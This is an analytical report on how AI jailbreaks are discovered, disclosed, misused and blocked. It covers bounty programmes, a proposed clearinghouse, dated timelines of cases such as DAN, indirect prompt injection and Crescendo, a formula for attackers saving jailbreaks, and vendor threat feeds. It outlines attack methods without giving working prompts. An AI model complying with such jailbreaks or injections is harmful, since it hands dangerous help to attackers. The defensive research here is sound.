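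Some skilled testers refuse to sign nondisclosure agreements. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News complained about the secrecy. One said the subject was in their area of interest but the agreement was a lot to ask. A finder who will not sign can keep the jailbreak private, publish it, or sell it. Anthropic has written that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels may push malicious researchers towards the black market.

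After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic launched a programme that lets anyone submit a cybersecurity jailbreak of the model through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Finders may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. They are not paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the differences from the weapons programme to outside pressure, since the shutdown had given Anthropic a strong reason to show that it takes cybersecurity reports seriously. The subject matter could also explain part of the difference, because software defenders need details of an attack to repair their systems, whereas the public can do little with the details of a jailbreak that yields help with a pathogen.

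In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic also promised to act faster. It said it was setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and that it would start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to let officials see its threat reports before publication. These measures should shorten response time for Anthropic's own models, but the commitment to notify does not cover other developers.

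### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive jailbreak reports year-round. It would check who the finders are, grade each jailbreak on a common scale with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Publication would wait until developers had had a limited time to fix the jailbreak. Finders would then get public credit and a payment from a fund that the developers support. The organisation would also publish statistics on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. Outsiders now have to infer these response times from a few cases.

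The clearinghouse would be modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988 and published notes on a few jailbreaks in 2025. Handling jailbreaks would bring some extra difficulties. The waiting period would often end while the technique still worked, as with Crescendo. The clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for the most dangerous subjects, which would attract thieves and foreign intelligence services. It could reduce the risk by deleting prompts once the developers had them, but it would then have less material for training shared classifiers, one of the uses Barton-Cooper and Gleave have in mind.

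One part of the system already exists in FLARE-AI, a free, open-source tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's coordination process, so people who find flaws don't have to look up the right contact at every company. The project is at an early stage, and it cannot make a company respond.

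Developers also have their own private channel. On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement between its members to share information. Its *Publications* lists a progress update on threats and vulnerabilities from February 2026 and a paper on information sharing and incident response from May. Through such a channel, a developer could tell the others about a jailbreak within hours without making it public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use it heavily and to publish how much they do.

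Amazon joined the Forum in May 2024, so it and Anthropic were presumably both members when Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Neither company has said whether the report went through the Forum before Amazon called the White House.

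## What the six timelines share and where they differ

The six cases include eight episodes with enough dates to compare, because the abusive images came in two waves and Microsoft and Anthropic each stopped a separate operation. Time Bandit represents the jailbreaks that researchers announced in 2024 and 2025 because its dates are the most complete. In the table, "by" means the event happened on or before that date.

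| Episode | Discovery | Report to developer | Publication | First malicious use | Mass use | Fix | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | By 15 Dec 2022 | None known | By 15 Dec 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | By 6 Nov 2023, partial | Publication to fix: about 11 months at most |
| Prompt injection | By 3 May 2022 | 3 May 2022 | 12 Sep 2022; indirect form, Feb 2023 | By Dec 2025 (fraud) | By Oct 2024 | None complete | Report to publication: 132 days. Indirect form, publication to mass use: 20 months at most |
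| Time Bandit | Nov 2024 | 16 Dec 2024 | 30 Jan 2025 | None known | None known | By 30 Jan 2025 | Discovery to report: 16–45 days. Report to fix: 45 days at most |
| Designer images | By 6 Jan 2024 | 1 Dec 2023, perhaps of another method | By 6 Jan 2024 | By 6 Jan 2024 | 24 Jan 2024 | 29 Jan 2024, partial | Publication to mass use: at least 18 days. Mass use to fix: 5 days |
| Grok images | By 6 May 2025 | Unknown | By 6 May 2025 | By 6 May 2025 | 31 Dec 2025 | 8 and 14 Jan 2026, partial | Publication to mass use: at least 239 days. Mass use to first restriction: 8 days |
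| Storm-2139 | Unknown | Microsoft found it, date unknown | Jan 2025, without the prompts | By Dec 2024 | No reliable count | Website seized by 11 Jan 2025 | Lawsuit to publication: 41 days at most |
| GTG-1002 | Unknown | Anthropic found it, mid-Sep 2025 | 13 Nov 2025, in outline | By mid-Sep 2025 | None known | Accounts closed, Sep 2025 | Detection to publication: about 59 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | By 11 Jun 2026 | Unknown; US government told 11 Jun 2026 | 12 Jun 2026, in outline | None known | None known | Switched off 12 Jun; new classifier by 30 Jun 2026 | Government letter to end of controls: 18 days |

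Only three episodes have a date for mass use. For the other five, nobody has counted mass use or shown that it happened. The order of events also varies. Website owners were using prompt injection in large numbers, often to keep AI systems away, before the first firmly dated attempt at fraud.

### Four patterns and what might predict them

Indirect prompt injection and the Grok requests were public long before they did widespread harm. DAN and the Designer images spread within weeks. In the Storm-2139 and GTG-1002 operations, attackers used their methods before the public heard of them. Researchers found Time Bandit and the Fable 5 technique, and the developers added protections before anyone had documented harm.

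Some techniques are hard to classify. Prompt injection took years to appear in online fraud but only about two months to appear in scientific papers, and Crescendo has no known malicious use and no complete fix.

Ease of copying does not separate the fast cases from the slow ones. Anyone could paste the DAN prompt, hide a line of text on a web page or ask Grok to put someone in a photo into a bikini, yet these techniques took from a few weeks to several years to spread or do widespread harm.

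The attacker's gain explains more of the difference in timing. DAN's users got entertainment and attention on the first day, whereas data thieves had to wait until assistants had access to data worth stealing.

A new product feature can increase the gain from misuse and reduce the effort at the same time. X's editing feature did this suddenly, and web browsing did it more gradually. Of the possible predictors, a new feature is the most useful for timing because the developer knows its release date in advance. But the evidence for a sudden effect comes mainly from Grok, where Musk's own post also contributed.

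Secrecy could explain why misuse came before publication in the Storm-2139 and GTG-1002 cases, but this is partly true by definition, since misuse that nobody publicises always comes before its publication. The secretive "Anarchy" family of 2023 is better evidence because it took nearly five times as long as the average family to reach prompt-sharing websites.

The finder's motive may predict the order of the dates better than any of these factors. The makers of DAN wanted an audience, so they published at once. Preamble and Kuszmar wanted a fix, so they went to OpenAI first. Criminals and spies wanted to use what they had, so the public learned of it last. But motive does not predict how long each step will take, and Preamble never got the complete fix it wanted.

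Eight episodes are too few to test five possible explanations, because almost any combination of them could be made to fit. A proper test would list techniques from a single month, record these factors before anyone knew the outcomes, and follow every technique for several years.

### Why an average would mislead

The mean of the three available figures for the interval between publication and mass use is about 290 days, taking the full 20 months for prompt injection. A company that allowed itself that long to respond would have been about nine months late for the Designer images. More episodes of the same kind would not make the mean much more reliable, because the dates are biased in several ways.

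Each discovery date is the latest possible one, because someone may have found the attack earlier and told nobody. Any interval measured from discovery may therefore be days or years too short.

For the episodes without known harm, the interval between publication and mass misuse has not ended. If Time Bandit had no mass use between its publication and October 2026, its interval is already more than 600 days and still growing. Leaving it out of the average or counting it as 600 days makes the usual interval look too short. Medical researchers have statistical methods for similarly incomplete data, from patients who are still alive when a study ends, but these methods need many more cases than eight.

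How hard anyone has looked for harm also matters. According to SecurityWeek, when Anthropic disputed the public claim of a Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026, it relied partly on a review of the model's recent use. That review concerned a different technique from Amazon's, but nobody has reported doing as much for Time Bandit.

The six timelines over-represent famous cases, because most of these episodes are on record either because they became very large or because a company chose to announce them. In 2023 about nine in ten families of jailbreak prompts stayed small, so the typical technique may never reach mass use. Choosing Time Bandit also biases the table in the developers' favour, because it has a recorded fix and Crescendo does not have a complete one.

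The definition of mass use can change an interval more than any of these problems. Mass use is measured in views for the Designer images, pictures for Grok and web pages for prompt injection. The 239-day interval for Grok ends with the surge of 31 December 2025, but dozens of people were already making such requests when the first articles appeared in May. If dozens of unconnected users count as mass use, the interval is zero. The choice of date depends on whether the concern is millions of images, as it might be for a regulator, or harm to individuals, such as a woman whose picture was altered in May.

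### Attackers who wait for a stronger model

Timelines also leave out jailbreaks that their finders have not yet used. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from 2026, argues that some attackers have good reason to wait. Models are improving quickly, so a jailbreak that still works next year should be worth more than it is today. But it may stop working before then if the developer improves a classifier, someone else reports the same method, or the next model is not vulnerable to it.

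The essay describes this trade-off with a simple formula. Suppose an attacker waits *D* months. The chance that the jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, so *h* is its half-life. The capability of models doubles every *T* months, and each doubling is assumed to add the same amount of value. If a jailbreak would earn $100 today, it would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value after a wait of *D* months, as a multiple of today's value, is then

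*U*(*D*) = 2^(−*D*/*h*) × (1 + *D*/*T*).

Waiting makes sense as long as the jailbreak gains value faster than it decays. Its value grows at a proportional rate of 1/(*T* + *D*), which falls as the wait gets longer, while the chance that it works falls at a constant rate of (ln 2)/*h*. The best moment comes when the two rates are equal, which gives a wait of

*D** = *h*/ln 2 − *T*,

or no wait at all if the result is negative.

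For *T*, the essay uses 4.3 months, based on measurements by METR, a research organisation that tracks the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. The formula then gives these results:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance that it still works | Value if it works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | None | 100 percent | 1.0 times today's | 1.0 times today's |
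| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60 percent | 2.0 times | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47 percent | 4.0 times | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30.3 months | 42 percent | 8.1 times | 3.4 times |

If an attack has a half-life of a year, an attacker who could earn $100 from it today would earn more on average by waiting 13 months for a slightly less than even chance of about $400.

### Testing the assumptions

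The answer depends heavily on the half-life, which nobody has measured for secret jailbreaks. Some public ones last a long time. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, V4-Pro. Greater capability does not seem to disable old jailbreaks by itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, and that the developer's effort seemed to matter most.

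Other jailbreaks may not last long enough to be worth saving. When OpenAI tested its models with a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, the share of requests that were not refused fell from 41 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months later. That is more than two halvings. If saved jailbreaks decayed at that rate, their half-life would be well under three months and it would be best to use them immediately. But a secret jailbreak probably has a longer half-life, because OpenAI knew the attacks in its own test and may have trained Astra to resist them, which it could not have done for a jailbreak it had never seen.

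Waiting also makes sense only if a jailbroken model remains capable. Earlier research had found that jailbreaks could make a model's answers worse, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 jailbreaks, most of them by experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and concluded that the models remained capable. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 supports this conclusion. With blocking switched off, Sol succeeded at 83.0 percent of cybersecurity tasks when OpenAI applied its best automatically generated jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it. With blocking on, the jailbreak's success rate was 10 percent at first and zero after OpenAI added more protections.

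The essay assumes that value grows by equal steps, but acknowledges that it may grow faster or slower. The finite waits in the table come from the assumption of equal steps. If value doubled whenever capability doubled, the expected value would be 2^(*D*/*T* − *D*/*h*). An attacker with a half-life longer than 4.3 months would then gain by waiting forever, which is absurd, and one with a shorter half-life should never wait. If value levelled off instead, because an attacker needed only a moderately capable model, waits would be shorter.

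The formula also assumes that an attacker uses a jailbreak only once, although the essay's reason for saving it is that use makes it easier to discover and block. An attacker might prefer to use it on a few targets today and again later. Let *b* be the proportion by which today's use reduces the chance that the jailbreak still works after the wait. With a half-life of 12 months, using it twice is worth 1 + 1.9 × (1 − *b*), compared with 1.9 for saving it. Saving is therefore better only if today's use cuts the later chance by more than about 53%. Careful use against a few victims might not cut it that much, since the software attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found went unnoticed for a long time.

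Attackers can also be impatient. Members of a criminal group may be arrested, fall out or need money. If there is an even chance each year that such problems will leave the group unable to use its jailbreak, a half-life of 12 months becomes an effective half-life of six. The best wait then falls from 13 months to 4.4. Intelligence services are probably more patient than fraudsters, so the model fits them better.

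There is little direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks. The essay calls it reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are, by analogy with software exploits. Google's reports offer some evidence against this, since the state-backed groups it caught mostly used public prompts or cover stories. But a group saving its best method would have used something ordinary in the meantime, and Google would have seen only that.

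Anyone who treats public sightings as the whole threat is therefore likely to underestimate it, and cannot tell from the sightings by how much. A year with few sightings may mean that few good jailbreaks exist, or that people who have them are waiting to use them. The essay adds that some skilled people may not have started looking for jailbreaks, because current models are too weak to be useful to them. If a much stronger model appeared, people could start using saved jailbreaks at the same time as new attackers began looking, and the intervals from earlier cases would be a poor guide to how fast either group would act.

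Reported misuse could also rise for a while because protection is improving. By the same formula, a developer that blocks jailbreaks faster shortens their half-life, which gives attackers a reason to use them sooner. Still, a lack of reports is not evidence of a stockpile, since there would also be no reports if attackers had nothing to save.

### How quickly skilled testers find jailbreaks

Nobody can count saved jailbreaks, but the time professional testers need gives some idea of how easily a capable attacker could make one. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Its report gives some of the times, and AISI researcher Xander Davies gave others in a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). The information on OpenAI's two most recent models with results comes from The Decoder and OpenAI's safety report.

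| System | Subject | Time to a universal jailbreak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed leading system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes, with a public attack | AISI |
| Unnamed leading system released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours, with a new attack | AISI |
| One unnamed model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours | Davies |
| The same model | Other harmful subjects | About 10 minutes | Davies |
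| Recent models from different unnamed developers | Biological misuse | From about 30 minutes to about 5 hours | Davies |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | The Decoder |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyberattacks | Often within hours, in every round of testing | OpenAI |

AISI usually withholds the names, so these figures can't be used to rank developers. They do show that protection depends on the subject. A model that takes hours to jailbreak for help with a biological weapon may take minutes for something else, because developers concentrate their safeguards on the most dangerous requests. The increase from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours is encouraging, but the first figure is the time needed to apply a known attack and the second is the time needed to invent a new one.

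For GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers had help that a real attacker would lack. They could see the reasoning of the model that checks conversations, the exact wording of its policy and, as they worked, how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer, and a novice much longer. But the results were still serious. Some jailbreaks let the model work through long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave its abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. For GPT-5.5, a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming how well the final protections worked.

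*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that combinations of known techniques still worked on some leading models in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood these FAR.AI tests, while AISI's testers succeeded against it. The results are compatible because the FAR.AI tests used fixed attacks and deliberately left out methods that adjust to the model's responses, whereas AISI's testers could revise their approach after each failed attempt. A model that resists every technique on a long list of known attacks can therefore still be broken by a skilled person within a day.

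### What counts as a new exploit

Both sets of results make it hard to say when an exploit is new. Timm and colleagues assembled their attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from papers, code collections and online forums. The blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations, nearly all of which would be new in the sense that nobody had sent that text to a model before. Yet *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack. A count of new texts could therefore reach thousands a week during months when a count of new underlying ideas might stay at zero.

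The timelines also depend on what counts as one exploit. If it is a particular text, it may be discovered only hours before it is used, and a developer can block it soon afterwards. If it is the underlying idea, it may have been discovered years earlier and may never be completely fixed. OpenAI's work on the jailbreaks that AISI reported could count as a quick response to each one, or as several failed attempts to fix the same weakness. Crescendo's timeline is similarly ambiguous, because later attacks that also escalate over a conversation could be new techniques or new versions of it.

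Quick rediscovery also weakens the argument that attackers will save their jailbreaks. A skilled group that can replace a blocked jailbreak with a day's work loses little by using the one it has. Saving one makes more sense when a replacement would take months, as it might for the best-protected subjects on the best-protected models. Those jailbreaks would be the least likely to become public before being used, and the hardest for defenders to anticipate from techniques already circulating.

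## Whether security vendors can give advance warning

At least one security vendor sells warnings about jailbreaks that are not yet public. 0DIN, a programme that Mozilla founded in 2024, pays people who find flaws in AI models and sells the resulting reports as a threat feed. In *Public Disclosures*, 0DIN tells prospective customers that they get "hundreds of days of early access" to its reports.

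A vendor may give customers early access to its reports without giving them much useful warning. Early access is the time between a customer reading a report and the public reading it. Lead time is the time between the customer reading it and mass use of the technique, which may begin before publication or never begin. To give a useful warning, a vendor must see a technique before mass use and correctly judge that it is likely to spread. It must then describe the technique precisely enough to help defenders without equipping attackers, and early enough for customers to respond.

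### From a paid submission to an alert

A finder first sends 0DIN a short summary. Under 0DIN's terms of 2 October 2026, staff reply within three business days to say whether the flaw qualifies and give a likely price. If the finder then sends the details, staff try to confirm within two weeks that the technique works. The flaw must be original, non-public and effective against the latest generation of a commonly used model. Payments go up to $15,000 for severe flaws, but 0DIN normally starts jailbreaks at a rating between low and high, for which the usual maximum is $5,000.

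Once 0DIN and the finder have a contract, 0DIN tries to contact the developer, which can ask for the full report. 0DIN's terms do not specify whether it tells developers before paying customers. It publishes a flaw in a model only after deciding, at its sole discretion, that the flaw no longer has much effect on mainstream models. If the flaw is in an application built on a model, 0DIN gives the application's maker up to 120 days and then publishes.

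Customers learn of the technique much sooner. Figueroa (2025) wrote in *ODIN Product Launch* that a new jailbreak reaches the feed within hours of passing 0DIN's checks. According to 0DIN, a report in the feed identifies the affected models and includes test results, sample prompts and the answers they produced. The feed also supplies signatures, detection rules that combine keywords, similarity of meaning and a language model's judgement. Customers can use the signatures to flag suspicious prompts, or run a scanner that tries the technique on their own models.

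The public entries contain little evidence about timing. 0DIN's list, which has shown 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones, does not include dates, but individual entries do. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Incremental Table Completion" Tactic* gives a disclosure date of 3 July 2025 and a publication date of 10 February 2026, 222 days later. The database AVID (2026) lists the same jailbreak with a report date of 19 February.

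An interval of 222 days fits the advertisement, but 0DIN decides when to publish and could lengthen the interval by waiting. The entry also does not identify who received the July disclosure, so customers may have received the jailbreak later. It gives no date for malicious or mass use, so readers cannot tell from it whether a customer who acted in July prevented any attacks.

The technique may also have become public before February. 0DIN published the entry because it had contributed a matching test to two free model-testing tools, Nvidia's Garak and Microsoft's PyRIT. If the test came out first, anyone could have learned the technique from it.

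### Round-ups of published research

Cisco's threat round-ups are free and mostly summarise research that is already public. The January edition (Cisco, 2025) covered four studies, including a version of Crescendo that fits the gradual escalation into a single message. The February edition (Cisco, 2025) covered four more, one of them co-written by Cisco staff. None of the eight summaries mentions use by criminals.

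Microsoft's researchers posted the Crescendo paper on 2 April 2024, so if Cisco's April edition came out on time, its alert followed the paper by a few weeks at most. The gaps for the 2025 editions are harder to establish because Cisco doesn't date the papers it summarises. A customer would have to open each paper to check whether everything in the January edition is new.

A round-up like this always comes after publication, so it gives advance warning only if mass use starts later. A summary of indirect prompt injection written several months after the paper by Greshake and colleagues could still have reached product makers before most of the fraud. A round-up would not have helped against DAN, which was spreading within weeks.

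The summaries also aren't written as filter rules. Cisco labels seven of the eight with codes from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but five of those seven have the same general code for jailbreaks. A security team can file the alert under its code but can't recognise the attack from it.

### Who sees a technique first

Bounties are the best evidence that a vendor can learn of a technique early. 0DIN rejects flaws that are already public, so if its staff check properly, they learn of every jailbreak they buy before it becomes public.

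But people who sell jailbreaks to 0DIN may not find the same ones as people who misuse them, a problem that Ablon and Bogart also raised about software flaws. A criminal with a profitable jailbreak has little reason to sell it for $5,000, and a spy has even less. A bounty submission shows only that the finder made the technique work, although 0DIN describes its feed as showing the tactics in use against deployed models. The technique may be new, or criminals may have already used it for months.

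0DIN probably has some evidence of how often people find the same jailbreak independently. Its terms explain how finders share a payment when several submit the same flaw, usually within seven days of the first report. The number of duplicates would indicate how common independent discovery is, and Ablon and Bogart estimated the equivalent rate for software. 0DIN could publish the number without revealing any prompts.

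Forums give vendors a wider view but less notice. In 2023, someone watching a Discord server could have seen the secretive "Anarchy" prompts more than three months before they reached websites. More open communities published their prompts immediately. In all three earlier episodes with a date for mass use (indirect prompt injection, the Designer images and the Grok images), the method was public at least 18 days before that date. A vendor didn't need secret sources to give warning in those cases, but misuse that stays secret is less likely to leave a date for mass use, and so less likely to be counted here.

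The developer is best placed to spot attacks on its own model because it can examine every conversation on its service. For example, it could see a jailbreak spreading from three accounts to three hundred before anyone posted it. A vendor sees only the prompts that customers route through its products, such as 0DIN's SusFactor, which scores each prompt before it reaches the customer's model. But a vendor whose customers use several developers' models may notice an attack that moves between those models, which no single developer can.

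### Surges of scanning before software flaws

Attackers' preparations may give warning even when their methods are secret. GreyNoise runs sensors across the internet that record unsolicited traffic, such as automated searches for vulnerable machines. A GreyNoise study published in July 2025 examined 216 spikes in scanning, password guessing and attempted break-ins since September 2024. All targeted equipment on the edge of company networks, such as firewalls and remote-access systems. A new flaw in the same technology became public within three weeks after 50 percent of the spikes and within six weeks after 80 percent.

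The spike may occur because attackers who know about an unpublished flaw are listing devices to attack, or because attackers experimenting with old flaws discover new ones. Either way, a defender who noticed the spike could block the addresses involved and prepare for an urgent repair.

GreyNoise (2025) had important limits. It found the pattern only for a subset of the products it examined, from eight manufacturers, and it excluded ambiguous cases. Most of the activity was attempts to exploit known flaws.

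Chance could also produce percentages like these. If a manufacturer disclosed flaws at random moments, about 14 times a year, the probability of a disclosure within six weeks of any given day would be 80 percent, and within three weeks 55 percent. Those figures are close to GreyNoise's results, yet they involve no warning signal. The real manufacturers did not necessarily disclose flaws this way, but the two percentages alone are not enough to distinguish a warning signal from frequent disclosures.

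GreyNoise's follow-up (2026) did include a comparison with chance. It analysed 147.8 million sessions over 103 days of traffic aimed at products from 18 manufacturers.

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Surges examined | 216 | 104 |
| New flaw public within three weeks | 50 percent | About half |
| New flaw public within six weeks | 80 percent | Nearly two-thirds |

The six-week figure for 2026 comes from Cybersecurity Dive (2026). According to SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures* (2026), the three-week result was 36 percent higher than expected by chance. If that is a relative increase, about 38 of the 104 surges would have preceded a disclosure by chance, compared with about 52 that did. The surges therefore seem to have some predictive value, but most of the apparent successes would be expected by chance.

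The amount of notice also varied widely. GreyNoise reported a median of 11 days, although CyberScoop's *Network ‘background noise’ may predict the next big edge-device vulnerability* reported nine. *Ten Days Before Zero*, GreyNoise's report on the 2026 study, describes eight surges before the disclosure of one critical Cisco flaw, the first 39 days ahead and the last two days ahead. For Fortinet, another manufacturer, the warning was one day. A defender who saw the first Cisco surge could not have known whether disclosure was a day or several weeks away.

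The most useful signal may also have changed between the studies. In 2025 GreyNoise emphasised that most spikes involved real exploits rather than scanning, but in 2026 scanning was the most common activity and gave the longest average notice. GreyNoise's founder, Andrew Morris, told CyberScoop that the pattern was "like clockwork now". In its report, the company more cautiously advised defenders to treat the findings as "hypotheses worth investigating", not as tested detection rules, and this description fits the results better than Morris's.

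### Decoy servers and what they miss

Attackers leave a similar trace around AI systems when they have to search for a machine to attack. Some organisations run models on their own servers with programs such as Ollama and leave the servers open to the internet, often without a password. Security vendors set up decoys that look like these servers and record who contacts them.

GreyNoise (2026) recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026, and identified two campaigns. In one, attackers tried to make the servers connect to machines the attackers controlled. In the other, attackers sent about 80,000 requests, many of them harmless questions such as how many states the United States has. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026) quotes GreyNoise's Bob Rudis, who concluded that the attackers were building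 lists of targets.

Zenity Labs (2026) found similar activity on its own decoys from February to June 2026. Hundreds of addresses sent tens of thousands of requests to check whether a server was working and which models it offered. The requests contained no exploits.

These decoys could warn companies that someone is looking for AI services to steal, perhaps to resell access as Storm-2139 did with Microsoft's. They are much less likely to warn anyone about a new jailbreak. An attacker has to test a jailbreak for Claude or ChatGPT on the real service, where only the developer can see the attempt. An attacker interested in an open-weight model can download a copy and test the jailbreak privately. Neither attacker has a reason to contact a stranger's server.

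A decoy that looks like a stolen model might still record a jailbreak if a thief used one on it. But the thief would already be misusing the technique, so the warning would be early only if few others were doing the same. Indirect prompt injection is easier to observe, because a vendor that regularly searches public web pages can notice an increase in planted text.

### The cost of reporting everything

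Even a vendor that saw every jailbreak early would have to decide which ones to warn customers about. In the 2023 data, about nine in ten families of jailbreak prompts stayed small. If the same share applied to the 859 public and hidden reports on 0DIN's list, about 79 would concern techniques that later spread widely. A customer who spent two hours on each of the 859 reports would need about 1,700 hours, roughly a working year for one person, to prepare for those 79.

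The vendor could instead send alerts only for techniques that nearly always work. When Shen and colleagues tested prompts on GPT-3.5, 27 percent of those from prominent families had an attack success rate above 0.95, compared with 12 percent of the others. Applying those rates to the same 859 reports gives a rough estimate of this policy's effect.

| Policy | Alerts | Techniques that spread | False alarms | Spreading techniques missed |
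|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report everything | 859 | 79 | 780 | 0 |
| Report only techniques that nearly always work | 115 | 21 | 94 | 58 |

The share of alerts followed by wide spread, *p*, would double from about 9 to 18 percent. But customers would no longer get alerts about nearly three quarters of the techniques that spread. For a customer that mainly fears one very harmful attack, missing those alerts could be worse than reading too many reports.

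The real figures for a bounty programme could be quite different. The 2023 families were already on forums or websites, whereas 0DIN's finders promise to keep their techniques confidential, which should make the techniques less likely to spread. More recent jailbreaks may also spread differently. A jailbreak can spread widely without causing serious harm, so the share of alerts followed by serious misuse would probably be lower than either percentage.

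The first ten entries on 0DIN's public list all have a low severity rating, although six have the maximum test score of 100. The rating may be a fair judgement of the harm each attack could do, but customers also need to know how likely other people are to use it, which the rating does not measure.

Vendors would make better predictions if they waited for signs that a technique was spreading. The small families of 2023 reached two sources on average, and the large ones reached seven. A vendor that waited until a technique had appeared in three sources could avoid many false alarms. But its customers would lose the time the technique took to reach the third source, and they would get no warning about an attacker who kept a technique private.

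Automation weakens the objection that extra signatures are a burden, because a customer that installs them automatically does not need to read every report. The burden *c* of an extra signature is then mainly the harmless prompts it blocks. Even if each of 859 signatures wrongly blocked only one harmless prompt in 100,000, together they would block about 0.9 percent of harmless prompts, assuming no two blocked the same one. The self-trained detector that Piet and colleagues tested caught nearly all the jailbreaks in their data with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. A single classifier that learns from the whole feed may therefore work better than hundreds of separate signatures.

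### Details that also help attackers

A working example is the most useful part of an alert for a defender, but an attacker would want it too. 0DIN partly addresses this by including sample prompts and answers only in its paid plans. Its free plan includes a dashboard, basic information about each report and downloadable tests.

Charging for the feed keeps out casual users but not criminals with money. 0DIN says the feed has multi-factor login, permissions for different groups of users and limits on automated requests, but doesn't mention any check on who is buying. Prompts could also leak from any customer. If 200 customers each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63 percent.

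Less detailed alerts are safer to distribute, but customers can do less with them. The surges GreyNoise detects indicate which manufacturer's products may be attacked, but not which flaw. Knowing the manufacturer is enough for a company to restrict access to its firewall or have staff ready to patch it. An alert that someone will soon jailbreak a particular model would be much less useful, because skilled testers usually find a jailbreak for any new model.

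A vendor could also build its knowledge of attacks into a product without showing customers the prompts. SusFactor, which 0DIN trained on thousands of attacks from its bounty programme, works this way. Customers get protection, but without the prompts they cannot test whether their own model is vulnerable, and they have to trust the vendor's account of how well the product works. Attackers might also buy access and try different wordings until one gets a low score.

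If 0DIN sends an example to customers before the developer has asked for the full report, the developer, who can protect every user of the model, may be among the last to receive it. A rule that developers must be told first would do customers little harm, since most of them depend on the developer's safeguards. Some developers' own bounty programmes, however, have secrecy agreements that may prevent finders from warning anyone else.

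### Blocking a jailbreak after seeing it once

A warning with one good example may be enough to start a defence. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well defenders could block a jailbreak after seeing only a few successful uses of it. They used six kinds of attack, including Crescendo and Skeleton Key, on GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, each with a classifier that checked incoming prompts.

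For each kind of attack, the researchers gave the defence one or more examples. They then had a language model write about 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests, a step they called jailbreak proliferation. They used the examples, imitations and harmless prompts to build five defences. One used text patterns to block matching prompts, and another retrained the classifier. A third compared prompts mathematically with known attacks, a fourth showed the classifier the most similar known attacks, and the fifth added protective wording to the user's prompt.

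Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example of each kind of attack, it reduced the average success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6 percent. The researchers also tested altered versions, such as Crescendo conversations in encoded text, to represent attackers who adapt. The reduction for these was 93.6 percent. The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

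Without the imitations, the retrained classifier still let through 12 percent of attacks, averaged over the original and altered versions, compared with about 1.3 percent with the full set. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped, though less consistently.

Text patterns, which resemble the simplest kind of signature, reduced the success rate of the original attacks by a factor of more than 15, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the retrained classifier did. A customer that copied only keywords from a feed would therefore probably be less well protected than one that used the sample prompt to create its own training data.

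The experiment is the best argument for selling working examples, but it predates the current generation of models and classifiers. Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions themselves, so they did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it and kept trying to defeat it. They acknowledged that such attackers might find weaknesses in the method. Crescendo still worked on some newer OpenAI and Google models the following year, although there is no evidence that either company had used this defence.

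Peng and colleagues also measured how many examples a defence needed, but not how many hours it took. In practice, someone has to notice the jailbreak, confirm it, retrain the classifier, check that it does not block too many honest users, and put it into service. They also pointed out that the approach requires individual failures to be fairly harmless, since blocking the second request is too late if one answer can cause a disaster.

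In 2025 Piet and colleagues simulated a detector that retrained itself every week, and in 2026 Anthropic had a new classifier for Amazon's technique within 18 days. A response time of one to three weeks therefore seems realistic for a narrow technique that the defender has seen, if the defender controls a classifier.

Many customers have no filter of their own. A small company that rents a model, for example, can either switch off the affected feature or wait for the developer. Its *R* depends mostly on the developer, so an extra month of notice from a vendor may make no difference.

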